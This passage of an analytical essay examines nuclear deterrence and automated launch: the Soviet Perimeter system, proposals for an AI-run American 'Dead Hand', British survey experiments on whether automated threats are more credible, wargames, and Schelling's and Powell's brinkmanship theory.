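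An internal paper from 1985 carries more weight than recollections. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the leadership would activate in a crisis. Podvig published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter, which was entering service that year, had already been fully automatic. The Soviet Union could have added an automatic trigger later, but Podvig writes that the idea never won enough support among the leaders.

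Podvig also suggests that Blair may have confused automation of the launch with automation of the order to launch. Once somebody had given the order, missiles could leave their silos without any action by the local crews, as in the 1984 test. Even in Blair's version, some people have to be present, but they have tasks to perform and no real choice. The Independent reported that other specialists consulted when Blair made his claim thought it unlikely but by no means impossible.

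Belyakov's paper also proposed, in brackets, "a notification to the adversary". He understood the point made in *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. The Soviet government never sent a notification, and Podvig writes that it did not try to explain even the basic principles of its command system to Washington.

Hoffman's account suggests why the Soviets might have wanted Perimeter even though they kept it secret. A leader who received an uncertain warning would have only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles in response to what might be a false alarm, or wait and risk losing the ability to respond. Perimeter let the leader instead pass the decision to somebody who would know whether bombs had actually fallen. That option could calm a Soviet leader whether or not the Americans knew about the system.

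### Perimeter today

In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed to a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. A former commander, Viktor Yesin, later described it as improved and working. Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed report that its central component uses artificial intelligence, but writes that its characteristics are unknown.

Russian politicians still allude to Perimeter. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Donald Trump of the dangers of the "Dead Hand" in a Telegram post. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Such an allusion may frighten people, but they can't tell from it whether officers still make the last decision. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system may still be active in some form.

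Russia's published doctrine has changed more clearly. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use once Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, before any explosion, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have published this mainly to make an attacker less certain, and that the command system probably still works much as the Soviet one did.

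### What Perimeter implies about overrides

Perimeter is weak evidence that a serious nuclear power once saw the need to remove humans from the decision to retaliate, though people often cite it as a real doomsday machine. Of the three weaknesses that a rival might exploit in a human decision-maker, it deals with only one, the risk that the leader is dead or cut off. A Soviet leader who was alive and in contact was as free as before to refuse to retaliate. If an American president had doubted that the general secretary would destroy the world over a limited attack, Perimeter would have given him no reason to change his mind.

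Perimeter may have given an attacker a reason to keep the Soviet leaders alive. They could choose restraint or negotiate, but if they died, the decision would fall to three officers who knew that Moscow had been bombed and with whom nobody could bargain. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that after Washington learned of Perimeter it signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly, but they offer no evidence for this. If they are right, Perimeter affected American planning by making decapitation less attractive.

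According to Hoffman and Podvig, the officers must authorise a launch, rather than merely having the power to stop one. An attacker could therefore still hope that they would hold back, since retaliation would not bring back their country. That hope would be slim after a nuclear attack on Moscow, when anger and a wish for revenge would push the officers to launch. Soviet leaders could have removed it by accepting the automatic trigger, but apparently chose not to.

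Soviet leaders' refusal to remove the human override counts somewhat against the view that such overrides must be eliminated, because they feared a decapitating strike as much as any government has. But Danilevich said they refused because the sensors were dangerous and unreliable. They might have decided differently with better sensors, and they may have thought the added credibility was not worth the risk. Perimeter also provides no evidence on whether automatic threats deter, because the Soviet government kept it secret during the Cold War.

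### Giving the authority to commanders

The United States also feared decapitation but relied more on people. Blair writes that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this arrangement, called pre-delegation, existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed in 1993 that it was still in force.

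The conditions are close to Perimeter's, but the two arrangements carry different risks. According to Blair, the American military held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, so a commander could physically give the order without any prior step by the president. In Podvig's account, the Soviet reserve post could do nothing until the leaders had sent the preliminary command. Soviet designers worried a great deal about an unauthorised launch and aimed to make one about as improbable as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

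Pre-delegation can also make a threat more credible while the president is alive and reluctant to launch, which Perimeter can't do. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a threat becomes more believable if authority passes to someone less likely to be put off by the prospect of mutual destruction, and that a rogue officer might act alone. But this gain depends on the chance of disobedience, since the official rules let commanders act only when they had lost contact.

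Some American equipment resembles Perimeter more closely. From 1963 until after the Cold War, the Air Force kept rockets that could broadcast a launch order over the missile fields, much like the Soviet command rockets. Minuteman crews still have to send what amounts to a stand-down message every six hours. If they fail to send it and do not reply within ten minutes, the missiles begin checking for a launch command from an airborne command post. As The War Zone explains, the missiles do not launch without a valid order, which a person has to decide to send.

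### The case for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that these arrangements were becoming too slow. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president as little as six minutes, too few to detect an attack, decide on a reply and transmit the order. They considered three ways to respond:

- building forces that could better survive a first strike
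- adopting a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent
- placing weapons near rivals' borders, to put them under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control

Their fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

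They stressed that the system would be more than an automatic "dead man" switch because it would assess the incoming threat itself. This assessment is also its main disadvantage compared with Perimeter. The Soviet system required nuclear explosions on home soil, which are hard to mistake, and a loss of contact with the leaders. Matt Field observes in *Strangelove redux* (2019) that the American system would not necessarily wait for a detonation. It could therefore act on a false warning when no bomb had fallen and the president was still alive and able to communicate.

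Lowther and McGiffin worried that a president would not have time to retaliate, not that a president would be unwilling to. They also wrote that AI had failed many times, and that they mainly wanted to make Washington face the problem, whichever solution it chose.

Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst, disputed the premise that new weapons leave a president less time to respond in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on a ballistic missile, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile warhead, so it would give a president more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been for decades. O'Brien read the new weapons as a way to get past American missile defences, as President Putin had described them.

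O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle the information it would receive. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, though they conceded that nuclear war allows no practice rounds. O'Brien replied that Go players can see where every piece is, whereas in a crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the satellites and networks that carry the rest. Michael Horowitz, who later wrote with Schwartz about automated threats, told Field in an interview that engineers would have to train the system entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has launched a nuclear missile attack on another.

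AI has improved greatly since 2019, and in many fields objections about what a program can do have proved wrong. These two objections depend less on how capable the program is, because even a better one would have no records of real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an enemy could still deceive or destroy its sensors.

Horowitz's point about the second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, matters most for deterrence. American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on them means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But an automatic launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. It could save lives only by persuading an enemy not to attack, and an enemy that expects the submarines to retaliate already has enough reason not to. With the earlier prize of 10 and punishment of 990, an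 attack would be worthwhile only if the enemy were more than 99 per cent sure that no retaliation would come.

The submarines would still need an order if the president were dead. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, restoring in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft, and "letters of last resort". British prime ministers write such letters by hand, and submarine commanders open them only if they conclude that the government has been destroyed. A letter removes the gain from decapitation without a computer. A rival wouldn't see it as a binding commitment to retaliate, because the rival cannot read it and the prime minister may have ordered the commander not to. At odds of 99 to one, though, a rival would have to be almost certain that the letter ordered no retaliation before attacking.

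## Experiments on whether automated threats are more believable

Historians know of no government that has used an automated launch system to threaten a rival in a crisis, and Perimeter was secret during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore asked people to imagine such a threat. They ran three survey experiments in Britain between September 2023 and October 2024, two with the public and one with Members of Parliament (MPs), and registered their predictions before collecting the answers.

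### An invasion of Estonia in 2030

The scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has just invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

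Respondents to the first study read one of two versions of this threat. In the first, Putin would make the final decision. In the second, he had announced that the response would be completely automated. Artificial intelligence would launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

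Carrying out the threat would invite nuclear retaliation, so Putin would have a strong reason to hold back if the choice were his. An override should therefore weaken this threat.

| | People asked | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher under automation | Lower under automation | More than 13 points higher under automation |
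| Study 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher under automation | No significant difference | Higher under automation |
| Study 3, October 2024 | 117 MPs | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both versions) | About 9 points lower under automation | No significant difference |

### The public's answers

In Study 1, about 400 people read each version. Automating the threat raised their average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by 12.3 percentage points (p < 0.001). People were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated (20 per cent) than when Putin kept the decision (10.9 per cent).

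However, support for crossing the line stayed between 42 and 47 per cent, so it differed by at most five points between the two versions. Some of the additional strong opposition must have come from people who would not have supported crossing the line in either version.

Putin could also gain a good deal of credibility by making an explicit nuclear threat, without automating it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a first stage in which all participants read a vaguer warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons. After reading it, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat, automated or not.

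Explicit threats led people to see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly increase any of these reactions, perhaps because the answers were already close to the top of the scale.

Automation did increase the fear of accidents. People who read the automated version estimated a chance more than 13 points higher that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might help the threatening side, because a frightened target may back down.

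That depends on whether backing down makes the target safer. In the island game, a rival that left the island alone faced no risk of punishment. In the NATO scenario, automation raised the estimated chance of a nuclear strike by about the same amount whether NATO held back or intervened. Respondents who compared the two risks would have had no more reason to hold back than they had without automation, unless they expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way. These estimates are averages from separate questions, and probably few respondents made the comparison.

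Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that belief in the threat accounts for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to cross the line, so something else also seems to have mattered. The estimate is rough because the experiment randomly assigned the kind of threat but not the belief, so some other attitude could have influenced people's answers about both belief and willingness.

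### What the change of wording shows about overrides

Schwartz and Horowitz worried that their wording had made the effect too easy to find. Saying that "a computer would make the final decision" was a strong claim, since a real automated system might well include an override. For Study 2 they cut that sentence and the matching one in the non-automated version, which gave Putin the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible. They were also less willing to cross the line, but the difference was too small and imprecise to rule out chance.

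The experiment cannot test the argument against overrides by showing that the threat became less effective at making people back down because the text no longer ruled out a human veto. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the two wordings on separate samples five months apart, rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other, and they changed both versions of the threat at once. A statistically significant result and one that falls short of significance may also differ very little in size.

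The new text also didn't mention an override, and it still described a "completely automated" response and a system that was switched on. Some readers may have assumed that Putin could cancel the launch and others that nobody could, but they were not asked. If most assumed he could, the credibility effect persisted despite a perceived override, which is evidence against the claim that automation adds no credibility while an override remains. If most assumed he couldn't, the result has no bearing on that claim.

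Study 1 does not settle the matter either, although its text came closest to ruling out a human veto. It compared a computer that decides alone with a president who must give the order. The two differ both in who starts the launch and in whether anyone can stop it, so there is no way to tell how much of the 12.3-point difference is due to each.

A direct test would need at least three versions of the threat:

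- Putin must order the launch.
- The launch is automatic, but Putin has ten minutes to cancel it.
- The launch is automatic and nobody can cancel it.

None of the three studies compared an automated system that has an override with one that lacks it. If the argument against overrides is right, people should find the system with an override no more believable than Putin's own threat, and the system without one clearly more believable. If the system with an override fell between the two, that would fit the earlier point that a leader who panics or freezes may fail to cancel in time.

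### Members of Parliament

For Study 3, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 117 MPs using the milder wording from Study 2. The sample's party balance was close to that of the House of Commons. Because the sample was small, Schwartz and Horowitz gave every MP both versions, in random order, after the vague warning.

Automation barely changed the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use, which averaged 38.5 per cent if Putin kept the decision and 39.1 per cent if the system was automatic. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under automation, a difference of ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was 0.18 of a point. The effect on support is statistically significant by either measure, but small.

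Giving every MP both versions makes a survey more precise, because researchers can compare each MP's answers to the two versions. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which such designs cut the margin of error by between a fifth and just over half. The known weaknesses are that respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, and that they may repeat an earlier answer to look consistent.

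Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that both problems are usually minor. But MPs are practised at working out why someone is asking them a question, and anyone who read the two versions in succession could see that only the automation had changed. Still, an MP who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have raised the estimate of nuclear use as well. A wish to look consistent could have hidden a small change in that estimate.

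The MPs put the chance of nuclear use about 3.6 points higher after the explicit threat than after the vague warning, a statistically significant difference. A gap near the public's 12.3 points would therefore almost certainly have shown up too. MPs seem to differ from the public on the question that matters most for credibility.

Schwartz and Horowitz point to an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and ordinary people almost always reacted in the same direction, and usually to a similar degree. In the experiments on automated threats they did not, which weakens one argument for relying on the surveys of the public. Public opinion may still matter indirectly, since politicians hesitate to defy it. A study of members of the Israeli parliament found them more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

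### Why MPs might back down from a threat they find no more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The first is that MPs made the same best guess about both threats but felt less sure of it when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite.

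Being unsure of an estimate does not by itself increase the danger. Someone who thinks the chance is 39 per cent, give or take 5, faces the same overall risk as someone who thinks it is 39 per cent, give or take 30. The explanation therefore needs a further assumption, such as that people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, as many do. The comparison with Pascal does not help, because if nuclear war were infinitely bad, any chance of it would be a reason to back down from both threats. MPs might also have expected an automatic system to keep firing after the first weapon, which would make a strike worse but no more likely.

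The second explanation is that an MP who wants to back down could more easily defend the decision to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The automated threat would then work by making it less embarrassing to give way, even if it didn't make nuclear use seem more likely. This is at least as plausible as the first explanation, and researchers could easily test it by asking MPs how they thought voters would react. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet, and the nine points may also be partly due to chance.

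Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty about a rival's machines makes people cautious. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes crisis games held in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. Each player led a fictional nuclear power against a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly chose which players to tell how far the rival had built AI into its forces. The two groups did not differ significantly in their opening strategies or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But when the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the players who had not been told hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. Some called this "escalating to de-escalate".

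The games are only loosely comparable because the rival had made no automated threat, and they had only 29 players, most of them American. Still, they suggest that professionals may respond to an unknown machine by attacking the weapons around it.

### Surveys and wargames

Respondents in these surveys risked nothing by sounding brave. They could support air strikes on Russian troops in a minute or two, without advisers, allies or a family in the target area. The high estimates of nuclear use are also hard to reconcile with the answers about what to do. MPs put the chance at nearly 40 per cent, more than four times the 9 per cent that was enough to deter state B in the island game, yet their average answer did not lean towards backing down. They may have cared much more about Estonia than B cared about its island, or they may not have meant the 40 per cent literally.

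Wargames reduce this problem somewhat, because players argue with one another for hours. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute over territory. They varied whether a team's nuclear command system could be hacked and whether the team could hack its rival's. Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, but some turned to automated launch or gave lower-level commanders authority to fire.

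Those teams were trying to make sure they could retaliate, so their choices suggest how a state might behave when it fears being unable to act. The choices are weak evidence about whether a rival would find the resulting threat more believable. Schneider and colleagues thought the players' overconfidence in these remedies made an accidental launch more likely.

A smaller RAND game, published in 2020, dealt more directly with signalling. Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and chose how much freedom to give those systems. They changed these settings during the conflict to show resolve, much as Schelling's driver throws out the steering wheel.

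But RAND also concluded from the game that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Schelling's point about the American soldiers in West Berlin. A government that replaces such soldiers with machines may lose one source of credibility while gaining another.

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong recalled that the machines in the game escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring, but the game came to include simulated human deaths, and it changed after them. The game was a single exploratory exercise about conventional war, with no comparison group.

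Some researchers now run these games with software in place of human players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) does this for a border crisis between two nuclear powers. However, such games cannot show how human leaders would react.

### Convincing a rival that the system is automatic

In all three British studies, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that two intelligence services had confirmed that the automated system was on, because they wanted to compare both kinds of threat in a strong form. A real government would have to persuade its rival that the system was on, and the rival would have good reasons to suspect a bluff.

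In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz give several of those reasons. Leaders dislike giving up control even over far less important decisions. A state is very unlikely to share the program's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation really does make threats work better, every nuclear state has an incentive to claim to have automated, since a false claim brings the same leverage without the risk of an accident. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch to machines, now or later. A rival that shared this view would ignore any claim to have done so.

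Some circumstances would make the claim easier to believe. Given recent progress in AI, few people would doubt that a state could build such a system. A leader who is losing a war might plausibly take the risk of using one. Schwartz and Horowitz think rivals might also believe an autocrat who distrusts his generals, though he may be just as unwilling to trust a computer with the decision. Spies and intercepted messages could also confirm the claim, as they did in the experiment.

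A reputation for honesty would also help, since a state caught lying would be less likely to be believed the next time. But a lying state loses credibility only if it is caught. If the rival crosses the line and nothing happens, the system's owner can offer the usual excuse of a faulty sensor, and the rival may never learn whether the system existed.

If a rival doubts that a threat is really automated, the benefit of announcing automation shrinks but doesn't necessarily disappear. Suppose the rival sees a 40 per cent chance that an ordinary nuclear threat is real and a 52 per cent chance that an automated one is, a gap close to the one in Study 1. Its estimate rises to only 46 per cent if it thinks there is an even chance that the automation is genuine, and to about 42 per cent if it thinks the chance is one in five. This assumes that the rival treats a false claim of automation as an ordinary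 threat. If it thinks instead that a government lying about automation is probably bluffing about the threat too, the announcement could make the threat less believable.

Proving that no override exists is harder than proving that the system is automatic. A public test could show that a computer can launch a missile without a human order, but not that nobody can cancel the launch or that the system is still switched on a week later. An intelligence service might obtain the program and find no cancel command, yet miss an engineer with orders to cut the power. Even in the Estonian scenario, respondents learned only that somebody had switched the system on, not whether anyone could switch it off.

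## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

A state may be able to deter a rival without proving that it has removed every human override. If the rival would gain 10 by defying a threat unpunished and lose 90 if punished, a chance of punishment just over 10 per cent is enough to deter it. Schelling built his theory of brinkmanship on this fact in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A side can create a real risk of disaster and leave the rival to decide whether to live with it, rather than threaten certain disaster, which the rival may not believe.

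Schelling wanted a threat of the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure," which means part of the decision must lie outside the threatening side's control. Saying "we may retaliate" isn't enough, because a government that says so admits that it has kept the choice, and the rival will guess how it would choose.

### Between a human veto and an automatic response

Take the island game again, with state B now losing 90 in a war instead of 100.

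| What follows if B seizes the island | Chance of war | B's average result | A's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can cancel the response, and always does | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| A chance device decides, and nobody can stop it | 11% | −1 | About 20 |
| The response is automatic, and nobody can stop it | 100% | −90 | 100 |

The chance device and the automatic response both give B a reason to leave the island alone, but B might seize it anyway because it values the island more than A thinks, misses the warning, or has lost control of its own commanders. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this, A loses an average of 20 with the automatic response, which makes war certain, and only about 4 with the chance device. Making no threat would lose it 10. Schelling called the chance device a fractional threat, and showed that it can be worth making when a threat of certain war isn't.

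Schelling's calculation assumes that the chance that a threat fails does not depend on its size. He compared this to a world with two sorts of burglar, those who steal for money and always respond to the odds, and those who steal for fun and can't be deterred. If burglars instead differ by degree, some who would ignore an 11 per cent risk would be deterred by a 50 per cent one, and the best threat is larger than the minimum.

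A fractional threat also survives defiance better than a threat that a person can veto. If an officer cancels the response, B learns what the officer will do next time. If the device fails to go off, B learns very little. Schelling compared concluding otherwise to surviving one round of Russian roulette and deciding that the game is safe. Suppose B initially thinks A's 11 per cent device is equally likely to be real or fake. If B defies A once and the device does not go off, B should still think there is a 47 per cent chance that it is real. After ten such defiances, the chance falls to 24 per cent.

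### How the risk builds up

Compellence needs a danger that is already under way. Schelling's example is a person in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other passenger won't believe this, but if the person starts rocking the boat, both may drown, and the passenger has a reason to row.

The danger has to be small at any one moment, because the rival needs time to comply. A driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun can press the accelerator to the floor and demand that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. This works because speed makes a crash gradually more likely. Schelling pointed out that if the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no reason to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

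Small risks add up, however. If each round of a crisis carries a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of disaster within *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 per cent a round, it is 9.6 per cent after five rounds, 11.4 per cent after six and 18.3 per cent after ten. Schelling imagined a threat that carried a 1 per cent risk each week, which would add up to about 41 per cent over a year.

Stopping can be hard because each new round seems to add little risk. A side that has survived five rounds faces only a 2 per cent risk in the sixth, and stopping would not undo the risks it has already taken. With 10 to win and 90 to lose, another round is worth staying for if there is slightly more than an 18 per cent chance that the other side will give way during it. If both sides overestimate that chance, each could make a series of reasonable-looking decisions, and together they could run a risk that neither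 would have accepted at the start.

### The highest risk a state will bear

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into mathematical models. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail.

Let *w* be the value of winning, *s* the loss from conceding and *d* the loss from disaster. A state that runs a risk *r* and then wins gets, on average, *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. It prefers this to conceding as long as

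*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* ≥ −*s*,

which means that *r* can be no higher than (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

If winning is worth 10, conceding 0 and disaster −90, the highest acceptable risk of disaster is 10/100, or 10 per cent. This matches the chance of punishment that deters B, because defying a threat and pressing on in a crisis are the same gamble. If conceding is instead worth −20, perhaps because the state's leader has made public promises, the highest acceptable risk rises to 30 per cent. If conceding is worth 0 but disaster is worth −990, it falls to 1 per cent.

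Both sides run the same risk in a crisis, so raising it favours the side that can bear more, which may not be the side that raised it. In Powell's analysis, no crisis occurs if both sides know which of them is more resolute. Suppose A would bear a 30 per cent risk and B only 10 per cent. B knows that A will outlast it and that it would gain nothing from any risk it ran before giving up, so it runs none.

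### When resolve is private

Crises happen in Powell's model because each side knows its own limit but has to guess the other's. He compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to bid higher wins, but both sides run the risk that the lower bidder was willing to accept, because the danger ends when that side gives up.

A sensible bidder stays well below its limit. In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent before the crisis ends. It would accept 10 per cent if that guaranteed a win, but a higher bid only makes a win somewhat more likely and adds to the chance of war. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real crises.

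The danger is greatest when the two sides seem evenly matched. If A thinks B is almost certainly weak, A expects to win, and B soon gives way. As A considers B tougher, both have reason to hold on, and the risk of war rises. The risk falls again once A is fairly sure that B is the tougher side, because A then gives up early.

The more determined side does not always win in Powell's 2003 model. A state's bid also depends on its reputation, so a resolute state that its rival thinks is weak may quit first. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that a state may be less likely to prevail the greater its resolve, and that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. These are possibilities in a simplified game, and governments are unlikely to follow its solution exactly. But they are a reason not to assume that a state can improve its position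 just by showing that it will accept more danger.

Powell reports a finding by the economist Barry Nalebuff that the total risk two sides run in a crisis does not depend on how quickly the crisis becomes dangerous. If the danger rises faster, they back down sooner. If an override halved the risk in each round, they would hold on for about twice as long. The override would then give diplomacy more time but would not make war less likely.

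The result holds only if both sides know the odds and can leave in time. It would fail if automated forces raised the danger faster than leaders could meet and agree to concede. It also applies only during the contest, so an override would still help when neither side is trying to outlast the other.

### Where the chance comes from

Schelling imagined the purest source of chance as a small black box containing a roulette wheel. The owner puts it down and tells the Soviets that the wheel will spin once a day, with known odds, and that a certain number will set off total war. The box will run until they comply, and the owner can do nothing to stop it. No real government has announced such a box, so in practice the chance has to come from somewhere else.

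In a crisis, forces go on alert, there is less time to check warnings, and frightened people make mistakes. Schelling argued that the danger of pushing both countries into this condition might deter Soviet aggression, even if Moscow was sure that Washington would never choose war. He thought sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 worked because it was risky.

A government has this kind of threat whether it wants it or not, but it has only rough control over the odds and can't easily tell others what they are. Schelling said that nobody can just announce that yesterday they were 2 per cent ready for all-out war and today they are 7 per cent ready. They have to do something that makes other people less sure that the situation is under control. Few governments want to tell a rival, or their own voters, that their forces might start a war by mistake.

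Pre-delegating the authority to fire creates a risk that grows with the number of people who hold it. If ten commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of firing without permission in a crisis, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would fire would be about 9.6 per cent. Their decisions might not be independent, since the same rumour could reach all ten. A rival can understand this risk without inspecting any software. Schelling also listed taking on headstrong allies as a way to make a war seem harder to control.

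An automated system could choose at random whether to respond, with an 11 per cent chance of going ahead. This would give its owner the most control over the odds. It would also reduce the harm from false triggers, because most would lead to no response.

For this threat to work, the power to cancel the response has to end before the random draw. If an officer can still cancel after the draw has come out for war, the officer will, and the chance of war is zero again.

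AI could add to the element of chance without anybody planning it. Johnson expects digital technology to create new ways for a crisis to escalate by accident, including false alarms, machine failure and unauthorised launches. Faster decisions and false information would make these harder to catch, and a third party could stage an attack and blame someone else. McDermott (2026) also expects AI and hypersonic missiles to increase misperception and time pressure.

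This does not make AI a good instrument of pressure. Brinkmanship needs a risk that the rival can recognise, and Johnson points out that leaders tend to see their adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they really are, and to overestimate their own control. Suppose the true chance of war is 12 per cent, but B believes it is 4 per cent. B expects to gain 6 on average by seizing the island, so it goes ahead. In fact it loses 2 on average, and A faces a 12 per cent chance of war because its threat did not deter B.

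### Leaders who can still call things off

Schelling argued that leaders deter an enemy by becoming so involved that they are not sure they can avoid a fight. He rejected the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing" about whether one would retaliate. By this standard, a leader with a reliable override leaves nothing to chance, however unpredictable the leader tries to appear.

An unreliable override still leaves the rival at risk. If officers would try to stop the response but have so little time that they would fail one time in nine, the rival faces an 11 per cent chance of punishment, which is enough to protect the smaller prize. The state has not given up control on purpose, but it has the same kind of threat as the owner of a chance device.

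The power to stop also matters once a crisis has begun. Suppose A starts a process that carries a 2 per cent risk of war each day. If A can switch it off, B can wait to see whether A loses its nerve first. If it stops only when B gives way, waiting will eventually bring war, so B should give way on the first day, after a total risk of 2 per cent. Schelling noted in a footnote that the more automatic the mechanism, the less reason the enemy has to test the owner's intentions and prolong the danger.

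This is perhaps the best argument brinkmanship offers for removing an override, since it suggests that removal could make a crisis safer as well as easier to win. But it depends on B understanding the situation and being able to comply. If B does not believe in the device, or B's leaders can't agree on what to do, nobody can end the danger, and after fifty days the chance of war would be about 64 per cent. Nobody can end the danger either if B has started a device of its own with a demand that A cannot meet.

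Johnson also notes that stepping back from a danger neither side controls may be less humiliating, because it looks less like losing a test of wills. That fits one explanation of why the British MPs were readier to back down from an automated threat.

Pauly and McDermott question whether loss of control is necessary at all. They criticize the usual reading of Schelling, in which leaders who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still signal that the matter is out of their hands. In a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, they write that unless a doomsday machine already exists, "leaders still must make a conscious choice to use nuclear weapons". Even if a missile goes off by accident and destroys a city, somebody still has to decide whether to retaliate.

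An accident seldom causes a disaster by itself. Somebody must also respond badly, perhaps out of the same anger or panic that can make a leader's threat believable. Pauly and McDermott name three mechanisms of brinkmanship, which are accidents, a leader's failure to control their own emotions, and a leader's failure to control subordinates.

Such failures are hard to use as deliberate pressure. A designer can set the odds on a random device, but no one can set the odds that a leader will lose their temper. A contributor to H-Diplo's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), a discussion of the article by scholars of diplomacy, concluded that whether brinkmanship works depends on the character and state of mind of particular individuals. A government can't know in advance who will be in office on the other side.

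Pauly and McDermott (2023) argue in *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making* that the risks of brinkmanship look greater when one takes human psychology into account. The emotions that make a threat believable can also lead its target to defy it.

### Does brinkmanship work?

The Cuban missile crisis is the case scholars cite most often. Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded from its records that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start it, that they were willing to accept some risk of it, and that they consciously manipulated the risk to affect what the Soviets could do. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, have since modelled the crisis as a game of Chicken in which both sides make moves over time.

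Trachtenberg nevertheless thought his evidence counted against Schelling, because the officials had not been eager to take greater risks than Moscow. Richard Betts, who studied a range of nuclear crises, similarly described brinkmanship as a strategy of maximising risk. Powell replies that both misread the theory. States in his model raise the risk reluctantly, and only because backing down seems worse. He is right about the model, but his defence makes the theory harder to test, because a cautious government fits it whether that government wins the crisis or gives way.

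The most direct challenge comes from the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. Using statistics and case studies, they found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. Schwartz and Horowitz quote their explanation that threats of nuclear attack for offensive political purposes "fundamentally lack credibility". If Schelling had solved the credibility problem, nuclear states should have won more of what they demanded.

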